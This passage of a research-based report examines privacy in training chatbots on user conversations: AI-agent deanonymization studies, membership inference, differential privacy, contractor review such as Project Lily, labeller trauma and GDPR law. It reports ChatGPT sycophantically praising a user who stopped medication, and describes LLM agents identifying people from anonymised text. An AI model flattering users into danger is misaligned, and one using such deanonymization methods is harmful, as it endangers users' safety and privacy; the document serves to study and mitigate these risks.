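A reader can also infer traits that the writer never states. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to guess eight traits, including age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that she lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

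Staab and colleagues then used a commercial tool to remove places, names, ages, dates and other details. GPT-4's accuracy at guessing location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text without place names. The researchers had worked out the correct answers themselves from the profiles and counted only those they were fairly sure of. The results therefore apply to people whose writing contains usable clues, and do not show how often a model could guess the traits of a random user.

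Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, had better ground truth because users reported their own traits. They collected real ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed messages in which users described themselves. A model then inferred users' country with an F1 score of 0.86, their gender with 0.76 and their age group with 0.51. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names, so those names may have raised the country score.

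The errors were systematic. The model mistook half of the women for men, apparently because it associated technical topics with men, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. De-identification may therefore leave some users exposed and others with false profiles.

A few traits can be enough to identify someone, even without a name. Staab and colleagues note that location, gender and date of birth together single out about half of the US population.

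### From ordinary details to a name

In the best-known failure of this kind, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users in August 2006, with a number in place of each username. Reporters at The New York Times soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia, using her searches about her town and people with her surname. Because all her searches were listed under the same number, the reporters could also see what she had looked up about her health and private life.

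Identifying people from their search histories took reporters time and skill in 2006, but it is now largely automatic. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave 40 of the AOL histories to an AI agent that could search the web. They excluded people who had searched for their own names and chose histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. They also gave it 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, and it identified one person, a member of their own group. The researchers selected promising material both times, so neither result shows how often ordinary users could be identified.

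In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to find each person. It identified 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their real names are easier to find than most.

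How well removing identifying details protects people depends partly on what they discuss. In December 2025, Anthropic published interviews with 1,250 people about how they use AI, with identifying details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works, and Lermen and colleagues judged that they had identified nine of 33 scientists. But when Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Scientists describe projects that they have also published under their own names, while most people have no such public record of their work.

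Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the interviewees were, so the true rate could be higher. To get around this, Wen and Li also wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with public web pages. The best models identified just under half of them. The researchers then took a sample of the transcripts that models had identified and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified 85.3% of that sample, which suggests that masking names does little to protect someone whose work and history are already online.

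The woman in the invented case is probably harder to find this way, since her illness is not on a public web page. The provider poses a different risk, because it may hold other chats from her account. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could match unlinked conversations to users whose earlier chats it held. They set the matching threshold so that no more than 10% of people without earlier chats received a false match. At that setting, the method recognised at least one conversation from 50–75% of about 30 programmers, and from up to about 10% of WildChat users. Software that masked names or changed the writing style barely helped.

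That false-match rate would produce a huge number of errors on a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the study does not show that a provider could reliably identify one person among them. But it weakens the claim that a chat without a username is anonymous to the company that collected it. OpenAI's promise not to re-identify such chats may protect users more than the unlinking does.

### When the model itself leaks

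The risk discussed so far comes from someone reading the text. A trained model can also leak information to people who never see the training set. De-identification reduces both risks, but other protections usually address only one. For example, restricting access to the training data doesn't prevent the trained model from leaking information.

A model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them, often when someone types the words that came just before them. Earlier research that Staab and colleagues summarise found that models memorise more as they get larger and as a passage appears more often in the training data. A message that appears once among billions is therefore fairly safe, but refusal training may use a much smaller dataset and may repeat it several times. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*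 (2026) examines leaks from small private datasets like these, including attempts to recover details about a named person.

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine only whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about their training examples, so the attacker compares the model's confidence in the text with its confidence in similar texts. The attacker normally needs a copy of the text, or something close to it. Most strangers wouldn't have one, but a former partner might have a screenshot. If the model was trained only on conversations flagged for suicide risk, a successful attack would also reveal that the provider had flagged that person's conversation.

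A classifier that returns only a score cannot write out a sentence it has memorised, so it almost certainly leaks less than a chatbot. Membership inference is still possible because the score can reveal the classifier's confidence. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) cites membership attacks on text classifiers from 2021 and 2024.

How much an attacker can learn also depends on their access. A user who sees only whether a helpline banner appears learns much less than someone who can request thousands of exact scores. Someone who stole the classifier would learn even more, particularly if the developer had built it from a chatbot that can still generate text.

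### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's influence at every step of training and adding random noise. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect more. δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. If δ is small enough to ignore, one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 2,981 when ε = 8.

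Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman's message was in the training data. After studying the model, the attacker could be at most 73% sure if ε = 1, and at most 99.97% sure if ε = 8. The second limit is close to certainty, so a provider should not describe training with ε = 8 as a strong guarantee. It may still be useful, because real attacks often fall far short of the worst case.

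The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If each message is a record and the woman wrote 20 of them, the limits multiply, so an ε of 1 per message becomes an ε of 20 for her, which allows a factor of about 485 million. To protect her as a person, the provider has to treat everything she wrote as one record, which requires more noise or less data from each user. This matters in practice because an attacker can try to find out whether any of a person's writing was in the training data. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) studies this kind of attack.

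Even protection for each user would not fully cover her sister, whose details would appear in two records if their mother also wrote about the illness from her own account. Differential privacy in training also does not stop a reviewer from reading the chats. It limits what a model can learn from any one example, which makes rare examples harder to learn from, including the unusual cries for help that a safety team most wants its classifier to recognise.

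### When the personal detail is the warning sign

Heavy redaction can remove the information that makes a message alarming. When someone is thinking about suicide, a specific time and place suggest a plan, but Privacy Filter masks dates and addresses, among other details. With a placeholder, as in "I keep thinking about DATE", a labeller can at least see that the writer has a particular time in mind, which a blank would hide. Replacing "Friday" with "later this week" keeps the urgency and reveals less, which is a good reason to generalise some details instead of deleting them.

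Recognizing other dangers depends on different details. A threat against a named colleague is more serious than the same sentence in a thriller, but the two may look identical once both names become PERSON A. Changing "I'm 13" to an age range that includes adults could hide that a child is asking. A dose that is safe for one person may be lethal for another, so removing someone's weight from the message could make a dangerous question look harmless.

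Realistic false values preserve more of the meaning than placeholders. In tests by Wen and Li, replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. In safety training, however, changing a medicine or a relationship may also change the right answer, so the developer would have to recheck the label after each substitution.

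Redaction can also lead a classifier to treat placeholders as a sign of danger if the harmful examples contain more of them than the harmless ones. That association doesn't help when users write real names. A developer can reduce this problem by redacting both groups in the same way and testing on natural text, but that test requires unredacted conversations.

For some messages, any edit that hides the author also removes the warning sign. The provider must then either leave the chat out of training or let a few people work with a version that someone who knows the author could recognise.

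## The people who read and label the conversations

Language models can now label text cheaply, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers still have people read some conversations. In the best-documented recent case, OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors mostly judged the tone and helpfulness of ChatGPT's replies. Reading the worst material can harm the reviewers who label it. Some measures that would protect them would also give more people access to users' chats.

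### Why people still read chats

A company has to decide what counts as harmful before a model can apply that decision. Its policy team may not notice that a rule against discussing lethal doses is unclear until it reads messages from a nurse checking a prescription and a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets. A model can suggest cases like these, but the company has to decide how to handle them and take responsibility for the decision.

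People also settle cases where experts disagree, and OpenAI's clinicians sometimes disagreed when they compared ChatGPT's replies. A model that labels such conversations will follow whichever view predominates in its training data, so someone has to choose that view.

Checking a model's labels takes much less reading than producing them by hand. Suppose a model has labelled millions of chats, and the provider expects about 5% of the labels to be wrong. To measure the error rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would need to check a random sample of this size:

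n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

The audit sample would hardly need to grow if the model labelled ten times as many chats. But a provider that wants a separate estimate for each of ten categories in each of 20 languages would need 365,000 chats. Checking the labels for rare harms requires more chats beyond the random sample. Audits therefore justify some human reading, though usually far less than labelling every chat by hand.

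Judging replies is probably the hardest job to hand over to a model, since whether a reply seems warm or patronising depends on how a person reacts to it. Models are also biased judges. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models tended to score their own text above other text of similar quality. A chatbot that scored its own replies might therefore reinforce habits that its users dislike.

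### Project Lily

For the September 2026 report on Project Lily, Cox relied on instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and conversations with a person who works on the prompts. A reviewer opens a dashboard and picks a task, which brings up a real user's prompt. She summarises what she thinks the user wants, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT replies.

According to *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026), each task has four replies. The reviewer marks at least three passages in each reply, explains what is good or bad about them, and scores the reply from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement).

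The guides are mainly about style. Reviewers look for condescension, flattery and too many emojis, and they check that ChatGPT does not pretend to be human. ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "as a chef, I like to", according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Reviewers flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy. One reviewer described the work as "very rote" and said the rules kept changing and often conflicted. Reviewers reportedly earned more than $50 an hour.

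Some of this work affects safety, because a chatbot that flatters people can endorse dangerous decisions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes reports that ChatGPT supported one user's decision to stop taking medication. When another user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. Cox notes that several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to suicides. Reviewers who mark down flattery may therefore help prevent serious harm.

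Even so, Lily was a general effort to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI runs it separately from its review of chats in which users may be planning to hurt someone, and the guide tells Lily's reviewers to escalate any possible safety concern. The purpose of the review matters for consent because a user might accept a stranger reading her chat to prevent a suicide, but not to make ChatGPT use fewer emojis.

Reviewers sometimes see a "user memories summary" above the prompt. It describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they may live. A reviewer reading a chat about a recipe could therefore also see facts from the user's other conversations. OpenAI may have a good reason for this, since a reviewer can't easily judge a personalised reply without seeing the information ChatGPT had about the user. OpenAI could still limit the summary to the facts that affect the reply.

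Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself, which suggests that the people who wrote them did not expect a human reader. OpenAI's Privacy Filter can miss personal information, and the guide tells reviewers to escalate any they find. The rule is sensible, but it may mean that a second person sees the information.

### When reviewers don't do the work

Lily is part of a much larger operation. OpenAI's various projects can include more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The rules forbid contractors from using AI for their work, and companies have fired several for doing so. Some contractors check the work of others for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or suspiciously fast completion. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which the document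 calls unreliable, or even Grammarly or AI translation.

The ban protects the quality of the labels, and it may protect users too. If a contractor pastes someone's chat into another company's chatbot, that company receives a copy without the user's knowledge. The checks can also reduce users' privacy, since the second contractor may have to read the same chat to judge the first one's work.

One contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they chose ratings at random or deliberately picked the worst reply. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of others rated the prompts too. One person's account can't show how common sabotage is. But a careless or dishonest rater reads the user's chat without producing the improvement that was supposed to justify reading it. A provider that defends human review as necessary should therefore be able to show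 that it produces good labels.

### What OpenAI had told its users

404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page, according to Constantin. The page lists the reasons staff and service providers may access chats, including to improve the models. OpenAI had published this wording by June 2026, so Miranda's claim that the company had never explicitly disclosed human review is too strong.

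The disclosure was still weak. Someone who read that authorised personnel "may access user content" would probably not picture a contractor marking up her conversation beneath a summary of her earlier ones. The person who works on Lily's prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Google displays a line in its Gemini chatbot, where people are more likely to see it, saying that humans review some saved chats.

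OpenAI's help page is also unclear about whether opting out stops annotation for safety. OpenAI applies the opt-out to human access for improving models. In a separate passage, it says it may send selected content to service providers for "data annotation and safety purposes", without mentioning the opt-out. A user could reasonably assume that opting out stops all annotation, but OpenAI could argue that the opt-out doesn't cover annotation for safety.

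Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over the review of private chats by "strangers", according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. European law requires companies to tell people who will receive their data.

### Reviewers at other companies

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review. According to Constantin, this review applies to users who have switched on the training setting, and Anthropic removes account identifiers first. The statement does not identify who reads flagged chats that fall under the safety exception.

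In 2025, contractors working on Meta's AI told Business Insider that the chats they reviewed often included personal details such as names and phone numbers. Meta responded that it limits the personal information contractors see, according to Fortune (2025), but it allows contractors on personalisation projects to access some of it. Personalisation may increasingly give reviewers a reason to see who a user is, as Lily's memory summaries also suggest.

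In 2025, Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former workers who trained xAI's Grok chatbot. Twelve said they had come across sexually explicit material, including users' requests for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. People hired to improve a chatbot's answers can end up doing much the same work as content moderators on a social network.

Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a report in The Guardian that Google's contractor GlobalLogic expanded its team of specialist "super raters" from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000. General raters started at $16 an hour and super raters at $21, more than data labellers earn in Africa and South America.

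### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

The worst known case began in November 2021, when OpenAI started sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya, to label. A TIME magazine investigation published in January 2023 found that the labels helped train a tool for detecting toxic content. The passages described child sexual abuse, murder, suicide, torture and self-harm in graphic detail. Much of the text appeared to come from the internet, so the case is evidence about how such material affects the people who read it, not about the privacy of ChatGPT's users.

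About three dozen people did the work, for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Three of the four workers TIME interviewed said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama disputed this and put the figure at 70. All four workers said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions after reading about the sexual abuse of an animal in front of a child.

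Workers and Sama also disagreed about mental health support. Workers said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, partly because staff were under pressure to meet targets. Sama said staff could see licensed therapists individually or in groups. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit material would be limited.

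Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal, for a separate pilot project. OpenAI said it had not asked for illegal images and blamed a miscommunication. Most of the text labellers moved to other projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content, while others lost their jobs.

In July 2023, former workers on the OpenAI project petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. The larger court cases concern people Sama employed to moderate Facebook. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta, which owns Facebook, could face those claims in Kenya. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle a similar case brought by moderators.

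### How strong is the evidence of trauma?

The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist had assessed 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators who were suing in Kenya, and had diagnosed all 144 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). He rated the symptoms as severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases. These figures don't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general, because everyone assessed had joined a lawsuit and volunteered for the examination, but they are strong evidence that many people in one workplace were seriously ill.

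A survey outside the courts found lower rates. Spence and colleagues (2024), in *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*, gave 213 moderators standard questionnaires and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Distress and secondary trauma (symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering) were worse among those who saw distressing content more often.

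That pattern suggests that the work contributes to the symptoms, but a survey taken at one point in time cannot prove it, because people who are already distressed may find more of the material upsetting. A survey of current staff may also understate the harm, because moderators who become too ill to work leave the job.

Most of this evidence concerns jobs that include images and video, so the rates should not be applied directly to people who read chats. Text gives readers more control, since they can skim or stop, and it doesn't show them a real injury. But the Sama workers mainly read text, and their accounts suggest that it can also produce lasting mental images. The American Psychiatric Association's criteria for PTSD allow for repeated exposure to disturbing details at work and do not require the person to have seen pictures.

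There is still little research on AI data workers in particular. In 2025, the labour rights group Equidem documented about 60 incidents of psychological harm among data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya, including depression, panic attacks and PTSD. Its interviews show that the problem extends well beyond one contractor, but they had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much more common these conditions are among people who do this work.

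Chats may also affect reviewers in ways that older studies could not measure. The woman in the invented case writes as though speaking to someone, but the reviewer cannot answer her or find out whether she survived. This seems a likely source of distress, though no good study has isolated its effect.

### Do reviewers consent?

Reviewers, like users, should know what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse. Many seem to have had neither the information nor the choice. Rachael Sawyer, who rated Google's AI through GlobalLogic, told The Guardian in 2025 that she was not warned about distressing content. She had not signed a consent form, and neither her job title nor her job description mentioned content moderation.

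In January 2025, contractors sued Scale AI, a large data-labelling company, alleging that work on prompts about subjects such as suicide and violence had harmed them psychologically. Scale responded that it warned people about sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and offered wellness programmes. If so, its process was better than the one Sawyer described. But a general warning at hiring does little to prepare reviewers for content that changes from one project to the next, so they need to be able to choose again when the material changes.

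A right to refuse also does little for workers who lose pay by using it. Sama's bonus rewarded people for handling explicit content, so anyone who moved away from it would earn less. A company could avoid this by paying the same for every category and excluding skipped tasks from productivity targets. It might then struggle to find enough volunteers for the worst categories, which would show that the pay or the protection was inadequate.

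The contractors who spoke to Cox did so anonymously because they were not permitted to talk to the press. A company has good reason to forbid reviewers to repeat what users wrote, but much less reason to stop them from describing their hours, their targets or the kinds of material they read. A broad confidentiality agreement also keeps information from users, since much of what the public knows about Lily came from leaks. A fairer agreement would protect the details of every chat but let reviewers discuss their working conditions and speak freely to a doctor, a lawyer or a regulator.

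### Which protections work?

Automated sorting can protect labellers the most, because it can spare them from reading some distressing text at all. A model can label the obvious cases and leave people the uncertain ones. But sorting can also concentrate the unpleasant material. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, the proportion of undesired text was almost 12 times higher in passages chosen by active learning than in a random selection. A provider that sorts chats this way should also reduce the number each person reads.

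Blurring has the best experimental support, but only for images. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested software that blurred an image and let the reviewer reveal parts of it. Blurring reduced the emotional impact without making reviewers slower or less accurate. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Google researchers Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) found that showing images in grey also helped, but that reviewers had difficulty working with fully blurred ones.

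For text, a provider could hide a passage behind a content warning, mask explicit words or show a summary first. These measures are easy enough to try, though neither image study shows that they would work. A summary might also leave out the phrase that determines the right label.

The evidence for **time limits and rotation** is weaker. The survey by Spence and colleagues supports limiting how often someone sees distressing material. But if harm rises steadily with exposure, dividing the same work among more people spreads the harm without reducing the total. Rotation reduces the total only if the risk rises faster at high exposure, or if breaks help people recover. Both are plausible, and a provider could test them by giving similar teams different schedules and tracking their health.

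Counselling can help people who are already ill, since therapies that focus on the traumatic memory are well-established treatments for PTSD. It is less clear that a brief session after a bad shift prevents illness. A Cochrane review of trials with accident and assault survivors, by Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), found that a single debriefing session did not prevent PTSD. The result may not carry over exactly to reviewers, who face repeated exposure, but it is still a good reason not to treat counselling as a substitute for reducing how much material they read.

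### When protecting reviewers exposes users

Shorter shifts require more reviewers. If 50 people each read distressing chats for eight hours a day and the provider cuts this to two hours, it would need 200 people to do the same work. If one person still reads each chat, a user is about as likely as before to have her chat read by someone she knows. But four times as many people now have a login, and any of them could copy a chat or lose a laptop. The provider can limit this risk by assigning chats one at a time, blocking downloads and closing access when a shift ends.

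Outsourcing involves a similar trade-off. A reviewer in Nairobi is much less likely than one in the woman's own town to recognise her sister. But outsourcing also gives the text to another company, often under different laws, and makes it easier for each company to blame the other when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Sama blamed each other over counselling and pay. The provider that chose the material should therefore stay responsible for the users and the reviewers, whatever its contract says.

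Giving reviewers the right to stop partway through a chat can also mean that more people read it, because someone else has to start it again. A model could make this less common by warning reviewers about the subject before they open a chat, which would reveal little about the user.

Removing the user's identity creates the hardest conflict, because it protects the woman in the invented case from the reviewer but also keeps the reviewer from checking whether anyone helped her. A provider could have a separate safety team act on urgent chats before the training copy reaches a reviewer, then tell the reviewer only that the team had dealt with the case. That would ease some of the reviewer's worry without revealing who wrote the message.

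## Data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A provider's terms are therefore not enough to make training on a chat lawful. Consent is one possible basis, but a provider can make a reasonable case for training a fraud classifier without it. The case is much weaker for chats about suicide, because the GDPR bans most uses of health data unless a specific exception applies.

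These duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. According to OpenAI's European policy, OpenAI Ireland Limited is the controller for ChatGPT users in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). For users in the UK, it is a US company, OpenAI OpCo. Before training on a chat, a controller has to answer five questions:

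1. Is the text personal data?
2. What is the legal basis for using it?
3. Is training compatible with the purpose for which the controller collected it?
4. Has the controller told the user?
5. Can the user object?

Chats about health or crime have to pass further tests.

### Is the training copy personal data?

A chat can still be personal data under the GDPR after the username is removed. A person is identifiable if the controller or someone else could work out who that person is by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology.

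The leading recent case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

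The Court held that a person's opinions are information relating to that person. It also held that coded text can be personal data for one organisation but not for another, depending on whether each could reasonably identify the author. Constantin explains that the duty to inform people depends on whether the controller itself can identify them when it collects the data. The case concerned the parallel rules for EU institutions, which the Court interprets in the same way as the GDPR.

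Outsourced chat review is similar to the SRB's arrangement with Deloitte. A contractor may be unable to identify the person who wrote a prompt, but when the provider collects users' chats, it must still tell them what kinds of recipient may see those chats.

In the invented case, even the most heavily edited version of the woman's message would almost certainly remain personal data for the provider as long as the provider kept the original, because its staff could compare the two. If the provider deleted the original, the edited version's status would depend on how easily anyone could still identify her. AI agents that search the web have made identification easier, so claims of anonymity are now harder to defend.

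A trained model can contain personal data too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set or obtaining it through queries, even by accident. A classifier that returns only a score should meet this standard more easily than a chatbot.

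### The legitimate interests test

The GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests, not consent, to train its models on chats, and cites the interests of "broader society" as well as its own. It relies on the same basis to monitor for misuse when no specific law requires it to.

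France's regulator, the CNIL, expects legitimate interests to be the usual legal basis for developing AI systems, according to its *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026). In *Large language models and data protection* (August 2024), the campaign group Privacy International argued that no other basis could apply to training language models, but doubted that indiscriminate collection from the web could meet the conditions.

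A controller has to pass all three steps of the test:

1. It must have a legitimate interest that is lawful, clearly defined and real.
2. Using the data must be necessary for that interest.
3. The person's interests and rights must not override it.

Safety training usually passes the first step of the legitimate interests test. The EDPB's examples of possible legitimate interests include developing a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraud and improving the detection of threats to an information system. But the CNIL gives more weight to a precisely defined interest than to a vague one, such as providing new services. A developer would therefore do better to state its interest as "detecting requests for help with fraud" than as "AI safety research".

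The second step is harder because "necessary" means more than useful. The EDPB considers the use of personal data unnecessary if a developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. Anthropic trained a weapons classifier on synthetic conversations, so it is difficult to argue that such a classifier needs users' chats for training. OpenAI has better evidence that real chats are needed to detect self-harm, since its 2022 classifier performed far better with real traffic than with the synthetic examples then available.

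It is less clear how good an alternative has to be. The EDPB refers to alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively", but it also quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who thought an alternative need only "perform adequately". If synthetic data produced a classifier that caught 85% of dangerous messages and real chats raised this to 90%, a provider could justify using the chats under the first standard but perhaps not under the second.

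Necessity also depends on whether the controller could ask people for consent first. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that passed members' details to sponsors for payment, the Court of Justice suggested that the association could have asked its members beforehand. The EDPB refers to this ruling when it discusses controllers that deal directly with the people concerned. A chatbot provider is in that position and can ask its users for consent at any time.

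The third step weighs the benefits against the effects on users and considers whether they would reasonably expect the training. The CNIL's closest example is an online coaching service that wants to train a chatbot on its clients' conversations. The CNIL concludes that the service needs consent, because clients expect confidentiality and may share sensitive information.

A chatbot provider could point out that its users know they are talking to an AI system, which makes some training less surprising, and the CNIL does treat the nature of the service as relevant. But the CNIL required consent because of confidentiality, and someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may expect at least as much confidentiality as a coaching client does.

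Benefits to other people can strengthen the provider's case. In the CNIL's example of a company building a tool against online property fraud, the public's interest in reducing fraud strengthens the company's commercial interest. Safeguards also help, but only if they go beyond what the law requires. The CNIL suggests, for example, early pseudonymisation (replacing direct identifiers with codes), synthetic data, protection against memorisation and an easy way to object before training starts.

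A provider could probably pass all three steps for a confirmed attempt at fraud if it had tried less intrusive data first. It would have more difficulty with a crime writer's chat that a classifier flagged by mistake, because the writer would hardly expect the chat to be used for training.

### Changes of purpose and the duty to inform

A controller does not need a separate compatibility test if it named training as a purpose when it collected the chat. It may need one if it adds a purpose later, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it extended its safety exception to AI safety research. For chats that users wrote before such a change, the factors to consider under Article 6(4) include the link between the old and new purposes, the relationship with the user, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences and the safeguards.

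Suppose a provider collected a flagged chat to train a misuse classifier and now wants to use it to teach its chatbot to refuse similar requests. The provider could fairly argue that the two purposes are close enough to allow this. Using the same chat to study whether models deceive their developers would be harder to justify, particularly if the chat mentions an illness. The provider would also have to tell the user about the new purpose before acting on it.

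Article 13 requires a controller to tell users its purposes, its legal basis and the recipients of the data, or at least the kinds of recipient. The EDPB interprets fairness to mean that a controller should not use data in ways that people would find unexpected or misleading. OpenAI's help page on human access may satisfy Article 13, but it does less to meet this fairness standard.

Different rules apply to the sister in the invented case, because the provider did not get her data from her. Article 14 normally requires the controller to inform such people, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider could probably rely on that exception here, since finding the sister to notify her would invade her privacy further, but it must still protect her data.

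In December 2024, Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. According to Constantin, €9 million of the fine was for lacking a legal basis, and the regulator also ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian television and radio. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, so the regulator's decision is weak authority for how the GDPR applies to training. The decision also concerned ChatGPT's early period, before OpenAI adopted its current terms.

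### Can a safety exception override an objection?

If Anthropic relies on legitimate interests for this training, the right to object is probably the most direct legal challenge to its safety exception. Under Article 21, a person can object on grounds relating to their own situation. The controller must then stop processing their data unless it needs the data for legal claims or shows compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. An ordinary business reason may not be enough, even if it passed the earlier balancing test.

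An opt-out switch is slightly different, because the user doesn't have to give a reason. The CNIL treats this kind of advance opt-out as an extra safeguard, and recommends that people be able to use it without any effect on their service. A provider could argue that it may exclude flagged chats from the opt-out, because the GDPR did not oblige it to offer the switch. But it could not then rely on the switch to justify training on those chats, and users would keep their right to object under Article 21.

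Suppose the woman writes to the provider to object, explaining that the chat describes her illness and that her employer does not know about it. Preventing suicide is a compelling aim, but the provider would have to explain why it needs her chat in particular. Losing one example would barely affect the classifier. Few people seem to use opt-outs, so the provider could not easily claim that objections would leave it with too little data.

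The result may be different for a man who finds a new way to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot. His chat may be the only example of the technique, and his reasons for keeping it out of training are likely to be weak. Article 21 therefore allows some exceptions for safety, but the controller must consider each person's reasons. A provider would find it very hard to defend automatically rejecting every objection about a flagged chat.

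Article 21 also requires the controller to bring the right to object to the user's attention clearly and separately from other information, so a sentence in the middle of a privacy policy is not enough. In October 2025, the CNIL published instructions for stopping chatbots from reusing conversations, and UNIL's *Artificial Intelligence and privacy* recommends them to the public, but the provider must still tell users about the right itself.

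*The Digital Omnibus and AI*, from ztfr.eu, points out that the right becomes largely theoretical after training. The CNIL suggests waiting a reasonable period between collecting data and training on it, and retraining models periodically so that later objections also take effect. A 30-day wait would have given the woman time to recover a little, look at her settings and decide.

### Chats about health

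Passing the legitimate interests test is not enough to make the use of health data lawful. Article 9 bans the use of special category data, which includes data on health, sex life, religion and political opinions, unless one of its exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not one of them. Opinion 28/2024 does not analyse Article 9, so its guidance on AI models does not address the hardest question about self-harm data, which is whether any exception applies.

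The woman's message is clearly health data, because it describes suicidal thoughts and treatment at a clinic. It also contains health data about her sister. The Court of Justice reads the category broadly. In 2024 it held that a customer's order for pharmacy-only medicines was health data, even though they did not require a prescription. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the ban covers a whole dataset if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them.

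A provider could consider these exceptions:

- **Explicit consent.** The user would have to agree clearly to this use of her health data. Accepting general terms or leaving a switch on would not be enough.
- **Vital interests.** This applies only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It might cover an emergency, but hardly training that takes place weeks later.
- **Information the person has manifestly made public.** A private chat does not qualify.
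- **Substantial public interest or scientific research.** Both need a basis in EU or national law. German law, for example, allows some research on sensitive data without consent if the researcher's interests considerably outweigh the person's.

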